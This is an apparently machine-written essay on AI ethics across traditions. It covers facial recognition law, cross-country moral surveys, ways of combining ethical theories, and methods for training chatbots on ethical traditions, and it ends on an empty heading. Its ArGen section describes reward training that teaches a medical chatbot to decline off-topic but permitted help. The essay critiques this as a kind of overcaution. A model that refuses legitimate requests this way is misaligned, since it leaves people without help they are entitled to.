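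Ministers argue from results, as might be expected in a country credited with utilitarianism. The foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) cites the Met's 962 arrests. But the High Court refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness, because its task was to decide whether the policy was lawful.

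In November 2026 the government promised a law under which police use must be proportionate and "intelligence led". The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also proposes an independent oversight body, which could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police could use the system only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". A deontologist would welcome a rule requiring suspicion, but this one is weak because wanted people could be present in almost any large crowd. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner asks how the government will define necessity and proportionality. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when the commissioner published the statement on 17 November.

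**China.** The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows face recognition equipment in public places only if it is needed for public security and clear signs are posted. Installers may not use the images for any other purpose without separate consent. Rules that took effect in June 2025 repeat the necessity requirement. Neither text requires police to name a suspect or get a court's approval, so police could probably scan the square lawfully. The 2021 law covers state bodies, contrary to Fung and Etienne's account of Chinese privacy rules, but it leaves them wide powers. Its reliance on public security departs from *Analects* 2.3, because the cameras keep order by detection and punishment. It also does not require officials to submit to the system first.

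**India.** The Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may limit only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. Parliament has not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which the government is bringing into force in stages, exempts work to prevent, detect or investigate offences from most of its requirements, including consent. The operation in the square would therefore face a constitutional test but few detailed rules. The exemption is almost the reverse of role duty, because it depends only on the purpose of the work. A drafter who took *vishesha-dharma* seriously would specify what each officer may learn and do.

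### Verdicts, conditions and evidence

The verdicts below concern the illustrative case, with a mixed watchlist and no particular reason to expect anyone on it in the square.

| Theory | Verdict | Conditions for use | Evidence the police must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Undecided; yes if a scan costs less than 0.013 units on average | Use only where the expected total beats ordinary policing | An estimate of the privacy cost, including for people who stay away; the number of additional arrests; the harm of wrongful stops |
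| Deontology | No | A short list of dangerous people, no milder method, and independent approval | Reasons to expect a named person at that place; a record of the alternatives tried; remedies for people wrongly stopped |
| Confucian ethics | No, until the police have earned trust | Upright officers, no use at lawful protests, and work with the community alongside the cameras | Interviews with people stopped by mistake; complaints and the replies to them; proof that officers face the same checks |
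| Hindu ethics | Yes, within the officer's role | A stated duty towards each person on the list, and no rewards for arrests | The reason for each entry; a log of who saw each alert; the pay terms of officers and suppliers |
| Buddhist ethics | No, until the police show that it reduces suffering | A compassionate purpose, and help for those arrested as well as protection for victims | A comparison with similar areas without cameras; follow-up of people stopped and arrested |
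| Jain ethics | No, while a less harmful method could find the same people | A written need, the smallest possible search, and regular attempts to reduce harm | A comparison of methods; error rates per face and per alert; tests of how many wanted people the system misses |
| Sikh ethics | No, if one group bears most of the errors | Equal protection from false alerts, and safeguards for staff who refuse to take part | Scans, alerts and stops for each group; the make-up of the crowd and the watchlist; the reasons for each location |

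## Choosing or combining theories when people disagree

The seven theories give different verdicts on the cameras in the square, but a government still has to decide whether to switch them on. If such disagreements followed national borders, each country could base its principles on one theory, and only the drafters of international texts would have to compromise. Psychologists have partly tested whether they do by giving people in many countries the same moral dilemmas.

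### Moral judgements in different countries

The largest of these studies is the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at MIT launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Players see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills one group of characters and spares another. Players click on the outcome they prefer, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row. The software varies nine factors: whether the characters are humans or pets, their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

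Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability that players spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared old ones. When players must choose between young and old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so players spared the young about 75 percent of the time. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Players only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

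Almost 493,000 players also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each changed the nine preferences by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players by how similar their scores were, which produced three clusters.

| Cluster | Examples | Distinctive preferences |
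|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Closest to the study's overall pattern on several factors |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | A much weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | A stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; a weaker one for humans over pets |

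These clusters match ethical traditions poorly. Japan shares one with Pakistan, and France is outside the one that contains much of Europe. The clusters also make national differences look larger than they are, because Awad and colleagues first rescaled each preference by how much it varied between countries. A country's rescaled score for sparing the young can be far below average even when its respondents prefer to spare them.

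Players from individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number than players from collectivist countries did. This contradicts a common account in which Western individualists protect each person while Asian collectivists look to the good of the group.

A later study of the same website's visitors suggests the same. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people about three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the diverted trolley also kills one worker, whose body stops it from going on to hit the five. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man in front of the trolley.

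In every country, more people accepted the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, and more in Loop than in Footbridge. Averaged across countries, acceptance was 81 percent in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. But the levels varied by country, and Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person for five than people in China or Japan were. Awad and colleagues warn that comparing only these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the most willing Western countries and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones.

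Relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships, was a better predictor. It correlated at 0.67 with acceptance of the sacrifice in Switch. People who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and losing a friend's trust does more harm where new friends are hard to find. The correlation reached 0.95 among Asian countries, but its reported significance implies that only six were included, and neither correlation proves that mobility is the cause. Still, ordinary social pressure could explain some of what commentators attribute to Confucius.

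*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) tested people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. People in all three groups objected more to a killing that required physical force, and the study found no strong link between a country's collectivism and its people's answers.

Individuals also make judgements that favour different theories. Everyone in the 42-country study answered all three questions, so in the average country at least 30 percent of participants would divert the trolley but not push the man. Neither counting lives nor a flat ban on causing death can explain that combination. Many people evidently care both how many lives are saved and how someone saves them, so a drafter who picks a single theory will contradict some of almost every reader's judgements.

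### Why a majority does not settle what is right

None of these samples represents a country's population. Players chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues estimate that about a third of those in the trolley study were young, college-educated men.

The dilemmas are also unrealistic. Players know for certain who is a child and who will die, while a real car can only estimate both. Because every dilemma offers two outcomes, players cannot choose for the car to ignore age. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when they added an option to treat people equally, most participants chose it. The preference for the young may therefore result partly from the design.

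Even a perfect survey would show only what people think is right. Moral Machine players also favoured executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, though less strongly than they favoured the young. The preference for high status was strongest in countries with the most unequal incomes. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to follow local opinion would protect poor pedestrians least where they are already worst off. The German rule against distinguishing victims by personal features forbids such programming, whatever a majority prefers.

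Opinions change too. People have steadily become more accepting of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge over recent decades, but that alone cannot have made pushing the man more right.

Surveys are still useful to a drafter because they show which rules will need the most explanation. Awad and colleagues point out that a government that gives children no special priority must explain why, and must expect a backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. A utilitarian would also count the lives lost if people refused to buy safer cars because they disliked the rules. But public opinion would then be only one of a rule's effects to weigh, and the majority's dislike of a rule would not be enough by itself to reject it.

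### Adopting one theory

The simplest procedure is to choose one theory and derive every principle from it. Readers can then trace each requirement to its reason, and two officials who face a conflict between principles will at least reason from the same theory. This suits an organisation that people join because they share its beliefs. A Jain charity, for example, can adopt a rule of least harm without having to persuade outsiders.

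A state has a harder task because it governs people who never accepted the theory. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free people who reason carefully will keep disagreeing about religion and morality, and that only oppressive state power could keep them all loyal to one doctrine. A benefits office that justified stopping payments solely by a utilitarian calculation would ask a Kantian claimant to accept a reason she thinks is irrelevant.

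People who favor using a single theory can reply that a compromise also contains moral assumptions and makes them harder to see. That is true, but it is a better reason to disclose the assumptions than to choose one theory. A government can publish its reasons and still look for reasons that most citizens share.

### Agreeing on norms for different reasons

Rawls proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same norms for different reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He distinguished it from a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the power to win. He meant it for the basic institutions of a democracy, so applying it to AI principles extends his idea.

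*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, may be an example of groups supporting the same principle for different reasons. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, describes its supporters as conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Its listed signatories include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, and Progressive Democrats of America. A union might support human control to protect jobs, while a church might support it because it thinks only people can bear moral responsibility.

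A drafter can test whether such a consensus will last by asking each supporter what would change their mind. Suppose the benefits office promises that nobody will lose a payment until an official has heard their side.

| Supporter | Reason for accepting the rule | When the supporter would give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Hearings prevent harmful mistakes | When hearings cost more than the mistakes they prevent |
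| Kantian | The office owes claimants a hearing | Only in an emergency, if at all |
| Confucian | The official and the claimant keep a relationship | When officials only read from a script |
| Jain | Hearings prevent avoidable harm | When another method prevents the same harm with less |

All four will sign the agreement today, but for different reasons. If the flagging program improves until hearings correct only one decision in 10,000, the utilitarian may want to abolish hearings, and the Jain may prefer a quick check by a clerk. The Kantian will then learn that the others never thought claimants had a right to be heard. The office can still use the agreement, but it should record the four reasons and say when it will review the rule.

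### Human rights as common ground

Some drafters start from human rights because most governments have already accepted them in treaties. More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although China has signed but not ratified it.

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is the broadest agreement of this kind. About 300 participants from 102 member states negotiated the draft in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO (2021). All 193 member states adopted it by acclamation in November, according to a UNESCO brochure. The United States was not a member at the time, as it had left the organisation in 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023.

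UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists four values: human rights, fundamental freedoms and dignity; a flourishing environment and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. A Buddhist or Jain might find more support in the second value than in a text that mentioned only people. The preamble, in a copy published by the Internet Governance Forum, adds that addressing ethical concerns should not hamper innovation. A government eager for growth could quote that against almost any restriction.

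Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But states apply it voluntarily, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) reports that the members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Their governments could agree to this rule because each decides what counts as mass surveillance. London's police scanned over three million faces in a year. Campaigners call that mass surveillance, while the police can call it a targeted search for people on a watchlist. Adoption by acclamation further hides such differences, because nobody counts votes and governments with doubts don't have to explain them.

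Rights are still better common ground than most shared terms. Courts have spent decades deciding what privacy requires in particular cases, and there is no comparable body of decisions on "harmony" or "human-centred". Rights are less useful for questions they were not designed to answer, such as how to treat animals or what character an official should have. They also conflict, and judges who weigh one right against another need some view of why each matters.

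### Weighting theories by confidence

A drafter who can't decide between theories faces moral uncertainty, which means knowing the relevant facts but not which moral view is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose treating it much like uncertainty about facts, at least when the theories' values are comparable. If *p*ᵢ is the drafter's confidence in theory *i*, and *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of action *a* on that theory, the weighted value is

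$$V(a)=\sum_i p_i\,v_i(a)$$

Suppose an official is considering whether to deploy a system, and not deploying it has a value of 0 on all three theories.

| Theory | Confidence | Value of deploying | Confidence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +10 | +5 |
| B | 0.3 | −40 | −12 |
| C | 0.2 | +5 | +1 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −6 |

The total is negative, so the official should not deploy the system. Two simpler methods lead to the opposite conclusion. One is to follow the theory the official trusts most, A, which favors deployment. The other is to give each theory a vote equal to the official's confidence in it, in which case A and C together outvote B by 0.7 to 0.3. Neither method accounts for how serious the wrong would be if B were correct.

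If deployment has a value of −10 on theory B instead of −40, the total becomes 5 − 3 + 1 = +3, and the official should deploy. The recommendation changes at −20, so it depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

The theories have no common unit. A utilitarian can express A's values in units of well-being. If B is a Kantian theory on which the system wrongs people, its supporters have no unit of wrongness and no way to convert between wrongness and well-being. Multiplying all of B's values by four would not change which action its supporters think is right, so the official can't use their judgements to decide whether to write −10 or −40. Philosophers have proposed several ways of fixing the scale, but none is generally accepted.

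If B contains an absolute constraint, its supporters might say that no finite number is bad enough to represent violating it. But if the official enters minus infinity, even a confidence of 0.001 in B makes the total minus infinity. Any theory that someone takes slightly seriously, such as one that forbids computers, could then rule out every project.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest rescaling the values so that each theory has the same variance, a measure of spread, across the available options. This stops anyone from winning by writing larger numbers. But with only two options, the rescaling puts deploying and not deploying equally far apart on every theory. The result is the same as the weighted vote, so the greater strength of B's objection has no effect.

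The calculation is often more useful when it compares more options. Suppose the official could also deploy the system with a human check on every decision, and this option has values of +7, −5 and +6 on the three theories. Its total is 3.5 − 1.5 + 1.2 = +3.2, which is better than deploying without the check or not deploying at all. It also ranks first after the variance rescaling. If one option is terrible according to a theory the official partly believes, an option that is slightly worse on the other theories may avoid most of the problem.

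Weighting theories by confidence works better for one unsure person than for a group of people who confidently disagree. A ministry would have to decide whose confidence to use. If it counted each theory's followers, it would in effect be holding a vote. If it used its own officials' opinions, it might have to tell Sikh citizens that it had given their ethics a weight of 0.02. A deontologist can also object that the formula assumes from the start that constraints can be outweighed. A committee can reasonably use the method in private to check whether it has overlooked a serious objection, but the weighted total would be a poor public justification for its decision.

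### Whether global principles impose Western ethics

Critics say that global AI principles impose Western ethics, a charge that would apply to human rights even if every government accepted those rights. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examined this charge in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), alongside the problems of nationalism and of an ethics centred only on humans. He thinks it also matters in practice, because governments that see the principles as a form of colonialism may block their enforcement.

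Coeckelbergh largely accepts Pak-Hang Wong's argument that human rights cannot simply settle such disagreements, because Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda and people interpret the rights differently. People in cultures that emphasise the community may also doubt that individual rights should come first. But Coeckelbergh warns that governments should not use cultural difference as an excuse.

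The charge combines two complaints, one about where the norms come from and one about who wrote them. Origin proves little, since an idea from any region can be right or wrong. Authorship matters more, because drafters who have never met the people affected will miss some of the harms. The early AI guidelines were vulnerable to this second complaint, as most came from rich countries. Varshney's argument from particular duty goes further than either complaint, because it would let communities replace the shared values in the models they use.

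Universalists reply that people everywhere have many of the same needs. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethics of human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace, which he thought the world's religions could reach through dialogue. Coeckelbergh adds that AI can worsen discrimination in any country, even though the victims differ. But he finds Küng's reply incomplete because some people don't want dignity or rights to be the foundation.

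Universalists have a stronger reply, based on the history of human rights. The Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted its first article to include *ren*. The other drafters added the word "conscience", an imperfect translation. In 1993, Asian governments meeting in Bangkok declared that human rights had to take account of national and regional differences, but more than 100 non-governmental organisations from the region met in the same city and defended these rights as universal. A government that rejects a right in the name of its culture may therefore be disagreeing with many of its own people.

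The complaint about authorship still applies to the Declaration despite this history. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote.

Both sides go wrong when they treat a culture as a closed system. Ambedkar studied under the American philosopher John Dewey in New York, then helped write a constitution that promises liberty, equality and fraternity. He later said he took those three ideas from the Buddha, not the French Revolution. Nobody can sort principles like his into Western and Indian ones, and knowing their origin would not show whether they were right.

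Drafters also need to consider culture while they are developing the principles. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood samples for what they understood to be diabetes research. University researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, and some of their findings conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe sued, and the university settled in 2010. A privacy rule based only on the medical risk to each donor would not have addressed the harm to the whole community. Such a rule could leave the same gap if applied to an AI system trained on genetic data.

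Pluralists try to avoid both mistakes. Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro developed this approach for information technology before the recent growth of AI. Ess thinks people can share some core values while practising them differently. Capurro, following the religious thinker Raimon Panikkar, holds that no culture is complete, so each has something to learn from the others. Coeckelbergh applies their ideas to AI and recommends bringing people from different cultures into the drafting, agreeing on a shared baseline, and allowing some flexibility in interpretation. Human rights could be one part of that baseline.

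The case for pluralist drafting is strong, because it addresses the complaint about authorship and includes people who may notice harms like the one done to the Havasupai. Flexible interpretation is riskier, because two governments can sign the same privacy principle and then allow buyers of the same camera to use the footage in different ways.

Coeckelbergh doubts that open dialogue can succeed while governments treat AI as a contest. The fallback is a Hobbesian argument that states should accept a few minimum rules because unrestrained rivalry would be worse for all of them. Such a deal is easier to reach because it requires no shared morality. But it is the kind of truce that Rawls contrasted with an overlapping consensus, and a state that expected to win would have little reason to keep it.

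### When the agreement is only verbal

The Dumfries House Principles on AI, published on 4 December 2026, show how much room for interpretation agreed wording can leave. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and participants continued the discussion in confidential talks. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as government, academia and civil society. The ten principles appear under another name in Hindustan Times' *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’* (2026).

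Every company Ditchley names is American or American-owned, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes the foundation as a charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe. The complaint about authorship therefore applies more strongly to this text than to UNESCO's, although the participating companies control AI more directly than most of UNESCO's member states do.

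Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all the headings. They would suit several theories, and each of the four below can be read in at least two ways.

| Heading | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" | Someone answers for the result afterwards | Someone approves each decision beforehand |
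| "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | Wait until tests show that a model is safe | Release it to a few users and learn from them |
| "AI must serve human beings and the environment" | Protect nature because people need it | Protect nature for its own sake |
| The benefits and burdens of AI "should be shared fairly" | Seek the largest total and compensate the losers | Leave nobody out, even if the total is lower |

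People who welcomed the principles already describe them differently. The first heading in the table requires accountability, but ABC News reports it as a demand that humans always be in control, and George Osborne of OpenAI said in Ditchley's announcement that companies must ensure "that people are always in control". A company could satisfy the heading without keeping people in control, by naming an executive who answers for a system that acts too fast for anyone to stop.

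The word "harmony" has acquired another meaning. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes the King as saying that technological progress and human values can develop "in harmony with one another". ABC News explains that he uses the word for a balance between modern society and the natural world. Chinese officials and the King can therefore both endorse harmonious AI even if the officials mean social order and the King means balance with nature.

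Constantin (2026) notes in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the Ditchley Foundation offers values and limits for judging choices, not a system of regulation. The foundation also says that the principles can't resolve every philosophical question. Vague wording does less damage in a text meant to start discussions than in one that an inspector has to apply.

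Drafters can find out how much they really agree by ruling separately on the same cases. Suppose two governments sign a principle against mass surveillance, then each decide whether it permits 40 different uses of cameras. Each permits 20 and forbids 20. If they had chosen at random, they would still have expected to agree on 20 cases, so agreeing on 24 is less impressive than it sounds. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance:

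$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.6-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.2$$

The governments are only a fifth of the way from chance to complete agreement. They could narrow the principle to the uses they both forbid, or keep the broad wording and publish the 16 cases on which they differ. Germany's commission on automated driving similarly disclosed which crashes it could not fully agree on, so manufacturers and legislators knew which question they still had to answer.

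## Training a language model on a chosen ethical tradition

Training a chatbot on a principle requires thousands of judgements about particular answers, each made by a person or another program. The company therefore has to settle the principle's meaning earlier than governments, which can sign a vague principle and argue about its meaning later.

### From a written principle to an answer

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This makes the model fluent but does not make it follow any particular ethical code. Varshney notes that the later alignment steps use essentially the same techniques whether the aim is to follow instructions or to observe social norms.

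Suppose the benefits office wants its chatbot to follow the principle "do not harm claimants". Its staff could write example answers, and the developer would adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. When a claimant asks whether her appeal will succeed, one writer may tell her that only 20 percent of appeals succeed, because he thinks false hope is harmful, while another may leave the figure out because she thinks discouragement is. The model will learn to give whichever kind of answer the office keeps.

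The office could instead use a reward score. The model writes several answers, and people or a second model acting as a judge score them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. How the tradition is interpreted depends on the judge's instructions and training, and on the weight the developer gives each principle.

A third method uses a written constitution, a list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own drafts against these principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Outsiders can read a published constitution but can't see how the model interpreted a word such as "harm" in each revision. The cheapest method is to put the principle in a prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation. Varshney calls this simple but not always reliable.

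### Ahimsa and dharma as reward scores

In *ArGen*, Kapil Madan used reward scores to train a medical chatbot on principles from Indian ethics. Madan started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and generated about 6,000 practice questions with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the training involved no patient data. The questions were medical, off topic, or a mix of both, such as one about a persistent cough and a phone plan.

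The chatbot wrote six answers to each question. Gemini scored every answer for ahimsa (here, safety), dharma (staying within medicine) and helpfulness. With *m* for a multiplier and *d* for a deduction, the total reward for an answer was

$$R=m\,(w_1s_1+w_2s_2+w_3s_3)-d$$

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the three scores, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are their weights. The multiplier is between 0 and 1 and falls when the answer goes off the topic of medicine. The deduction is up to 1 for a serious violation.

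Suppose dharma has a weight of 0.4, and ahimsa and helpfulness have weights of 0.3 each. An answer that addresses both the cough and the phone plan might score 0.9 for ahimsa, 0.5 for dharma and 0.9 for helpfulness, a weighted sum of 0.74. If the judge finds that it strays far outside medicine, the multiplier is 0 and the deduction is 1, so the reward is −1. An answer that addresses the cough but declines to discuss the phone plan might score 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.88. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to decline to discuss phone plans.

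Madan tested the chatbot on 100 difficult medical scenarios and used the untrained Llama model as the baseline. The main judge was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the training. Gemini also scored the answers.

| Measure | Claude: before | Claude: after | Gemini: before | Gemini: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharma score | 0.564 | 0.964 | 0.506 | 0.906 |
| Answers that broke the dharma rule | 34% | 4% | 33% | 4% |
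| Ahimsa score | 0.772 | 0.812 | 0.755 | 0.902 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.595 | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.748 |
| Combined score | 0.636 | 0.795 | 0.637 | 0.857 |

The reported 70.9 percent improvement is the 0.400 rise in the dharma score given by Claude, divided by the starting score of 0.564. Both judges scored the chatbot far higher on keeping to medicine after training, so that result is fairly secure. Their scores conflicted on whether it had become more or less helpful. Gemini's scores also showed a much larger gain in safety than Claude's, perhaps because training had fitted the chatbot to Gemini's scoring.

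Madan used the same test to choose the best of 15 saved versions and to report its performance. This overstates the result only slightly, because the version Madan used as a typical case had a combined score of 0.783. On another 25 questions designed to provoke violations, the share of answers that broke the dharma rule fell from 44 to 16 percent.

The paper gives two sets of weights. One gives ahimsa 0.4, to reflect the priority of safety, and the other gives dharma 0.4. Only the second produces the reported baseline:

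$$0.4\times 0.564+0.3\times 0.772+0.3\times 0.595\approx 0.636$$

The combined scores therefore give more weight to staying on topic than to avoiding harm. With the other weights, the overall gain would be 19 percent instead of 25.

### What the scope check keeps of dharma

In the published code, a judge model sorts questions and answers into four classes: core medicine, closely related matters such as health insurance, loosely related topics, and subjects outside medicine such as law and finance. The code then multiplies the answer's reward by a factor that depends on both classes. For a question about core medicine, a loosely related answer keeps 30 percent of its reward and an answer outside medicine keeps none.

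Madan could call the dharma score "topic control" without changing the calculation, and an airline might want the same check for its booking assistant. The check preserves one part of *dharma*, the idea that people should do their own job and not someone else's. But role duty also depends on who is asking and what the person in the role owes them, and the check ignores both. If a patient with asthma wants help writing to her landlord about mould, a good doctor might write the letter, but the check could class it as legal advice and cancel the reward.

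The code also narrows ahimsa to checking whether an answer gives dangerous advice and whether it refers the patient to a doctor with the right urgency. If a patient describes an emergency and the answer doesn't mention getting medical help, the referral formula removes only a third of the judge's safety score, whereas an answer that goes off topic can lose its whole reward. The design thus treats staying on topic as a constraint and a missing referral as a penalty to weigh, although a Jain would expect the reverse from something named after ahimsa.

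Madan acknowledges that such translation is "inherently reductive". Madan reports lifelong cultural familiarity with the Indian traditions but no academic credentials in religion or philosophy, and thinks a real product should take its principles from formal consultation. Madan also says further tests are needed to establish whether the chatbot learned the concept of duty or only "brittle, keyword-based heuristics". Another worry is that judge models tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty such as "I am not a doctor", even though a safety score should reward them.

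Madan claims that the method has the advantage of rules auditors can read, but an auditor who reads them will miss most of what shaped the chatbot. In a test of the separate parts, removing the coded penalties lowered Claude's combined score by 1.4 percent, while removing the judge's reward scores lowered it by 5.9 percent. Even the coded penalties depend on a model to classify each answer.

### Adapters chosen by context

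Varshney, who wants communities to set their own models' values, proposes a design that could hold many moral codes at once. Each community would make an adapter, a small set of numbers added to the weights of an open model. If *W* is a table of weights in the model, the adapted table is

$$W'=W+BA$$

*B* and *A* are much smaller tables than *W*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. Varshney chose this technique because most organisations can't afford to retrain a whole model.

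The adapters would go into a public library, and a controller would pick one or combine several to suit the user's situation. *ArGen* fixes one role during training, but this design could apply different duties when a claimant, an investigator or a landlord asks about the same claim, which is closer to role duty. Varshney also hopes to derive values from stories, painting and dance, but acknowledges many open questions about how to do so.

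The controller would itself need moral guidance. Varshney suggests a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and learns from feedback which work best. Someone would therefore have to score the moral quality of its choices. Varshney notes that no benchmarks exist for context-specific harms, and that *karma* does not help because the tradition does not usually explain how it is calculated. The controller also has to verify who is asking. When Varshney wrote, nobody had demonstrated such a controller with a language model.

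### Buddhist principles in a prompt

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, tried the simplest method, which is to add instructions to the prompt without retraining the model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 potentially harmful requests from a safety benchmark, first unaltered and then with instructions based on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (the absence of a strict boundary between self and others) and boundless care. The average safety score rose from 59.4 out of 100 without the instructions to 74.7 with all four principles together. With boundless care alone, it was 71.6. With emptiness alone, it was 64.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

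GPT-4o was also the judge, and 40 percent of the score was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance. A rise of 38 points in those three qualities would account for the whole gain of 15.3 even if the answers were no less harmful. The prompt also included instructions to show several of the qualities the judge scored, such as compassion and honesty about uncertainty. When asked for psychological tricks to stop a girlfriend from leaving, GPT-4o refused with or without the instructions, and with them it added advice about impermanence and clinging.

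The experiment did not include a purely secular prompt of similar length for comparison. The closest version asked GPT-4o to reflect on its biases, the possible harms and the limits of its knowledge before answering. It used little Buddhist language and still gained 9.4 points, so much of the improvement may come from asking the model to think first.

Laukkonen and colleagues see the experiment as a pilot and would prefer to build the principles into training. They warn that companies might call a product "mindful" merely for branding, and suggest independent certification like that for organic food.

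Prompts based on Western theories can also change a model's vocabulary without changing its decision. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave models ten ethical prompts before trolley-type dilemmas. The models chose to intervene at almost the same rate after a one-sentence utilitarian slogan (82 percent) as after a list of virtue rules (80 percent). After a deontological prompt, the rate was 63 percent, and 14 percent of the explanations conflicted with the answer, the highest share for any prompt. The rules often included "never harm innocents", but the models switched to weighing consequences when the stakes were high.

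### Whether models lean towards one theory

A model may lean towards an ethical theory even if nobody chose one for it. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) retested the claim on four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, varying the wording and asking each version of the question 100 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

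| Model | Lever: "Should I?" | Lever: "Is it morally permissible?" | Footbridge: "Should I?", scene described | Footbridge: "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 97 | 43 | 9 |

On the lever question, GPT-4o's rate of endorsing the pull rose from 14 to 99 percent when the wording changed. This doesn't show a shift to utilitarianism, because 69 percent of its answers to the first wording were refusals or gave no clear verdict. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, endorsed pulling the lever every time, so reasoning can't explain the utilitarian answers. On the footbridge question, the reasoning models were usually more likely to endorse pushing someone, which partly supports the original claim.

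GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30 percent of its answers on 5 March but in 14 percent nine days later, although the model and the question were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or servers. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The label "utilitarian" is also doubtful. Many deontologists think pulling the lever is permissible, as did most people in the 42-country study. GPT-4o nearly always permits pulling the lever and never permits the push, which is an exaggerated version of what many people think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes the same exaggeration in tests based on the Moral Machine, where models give nearly deterministic answers to questions that divide people.

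### The language of the question

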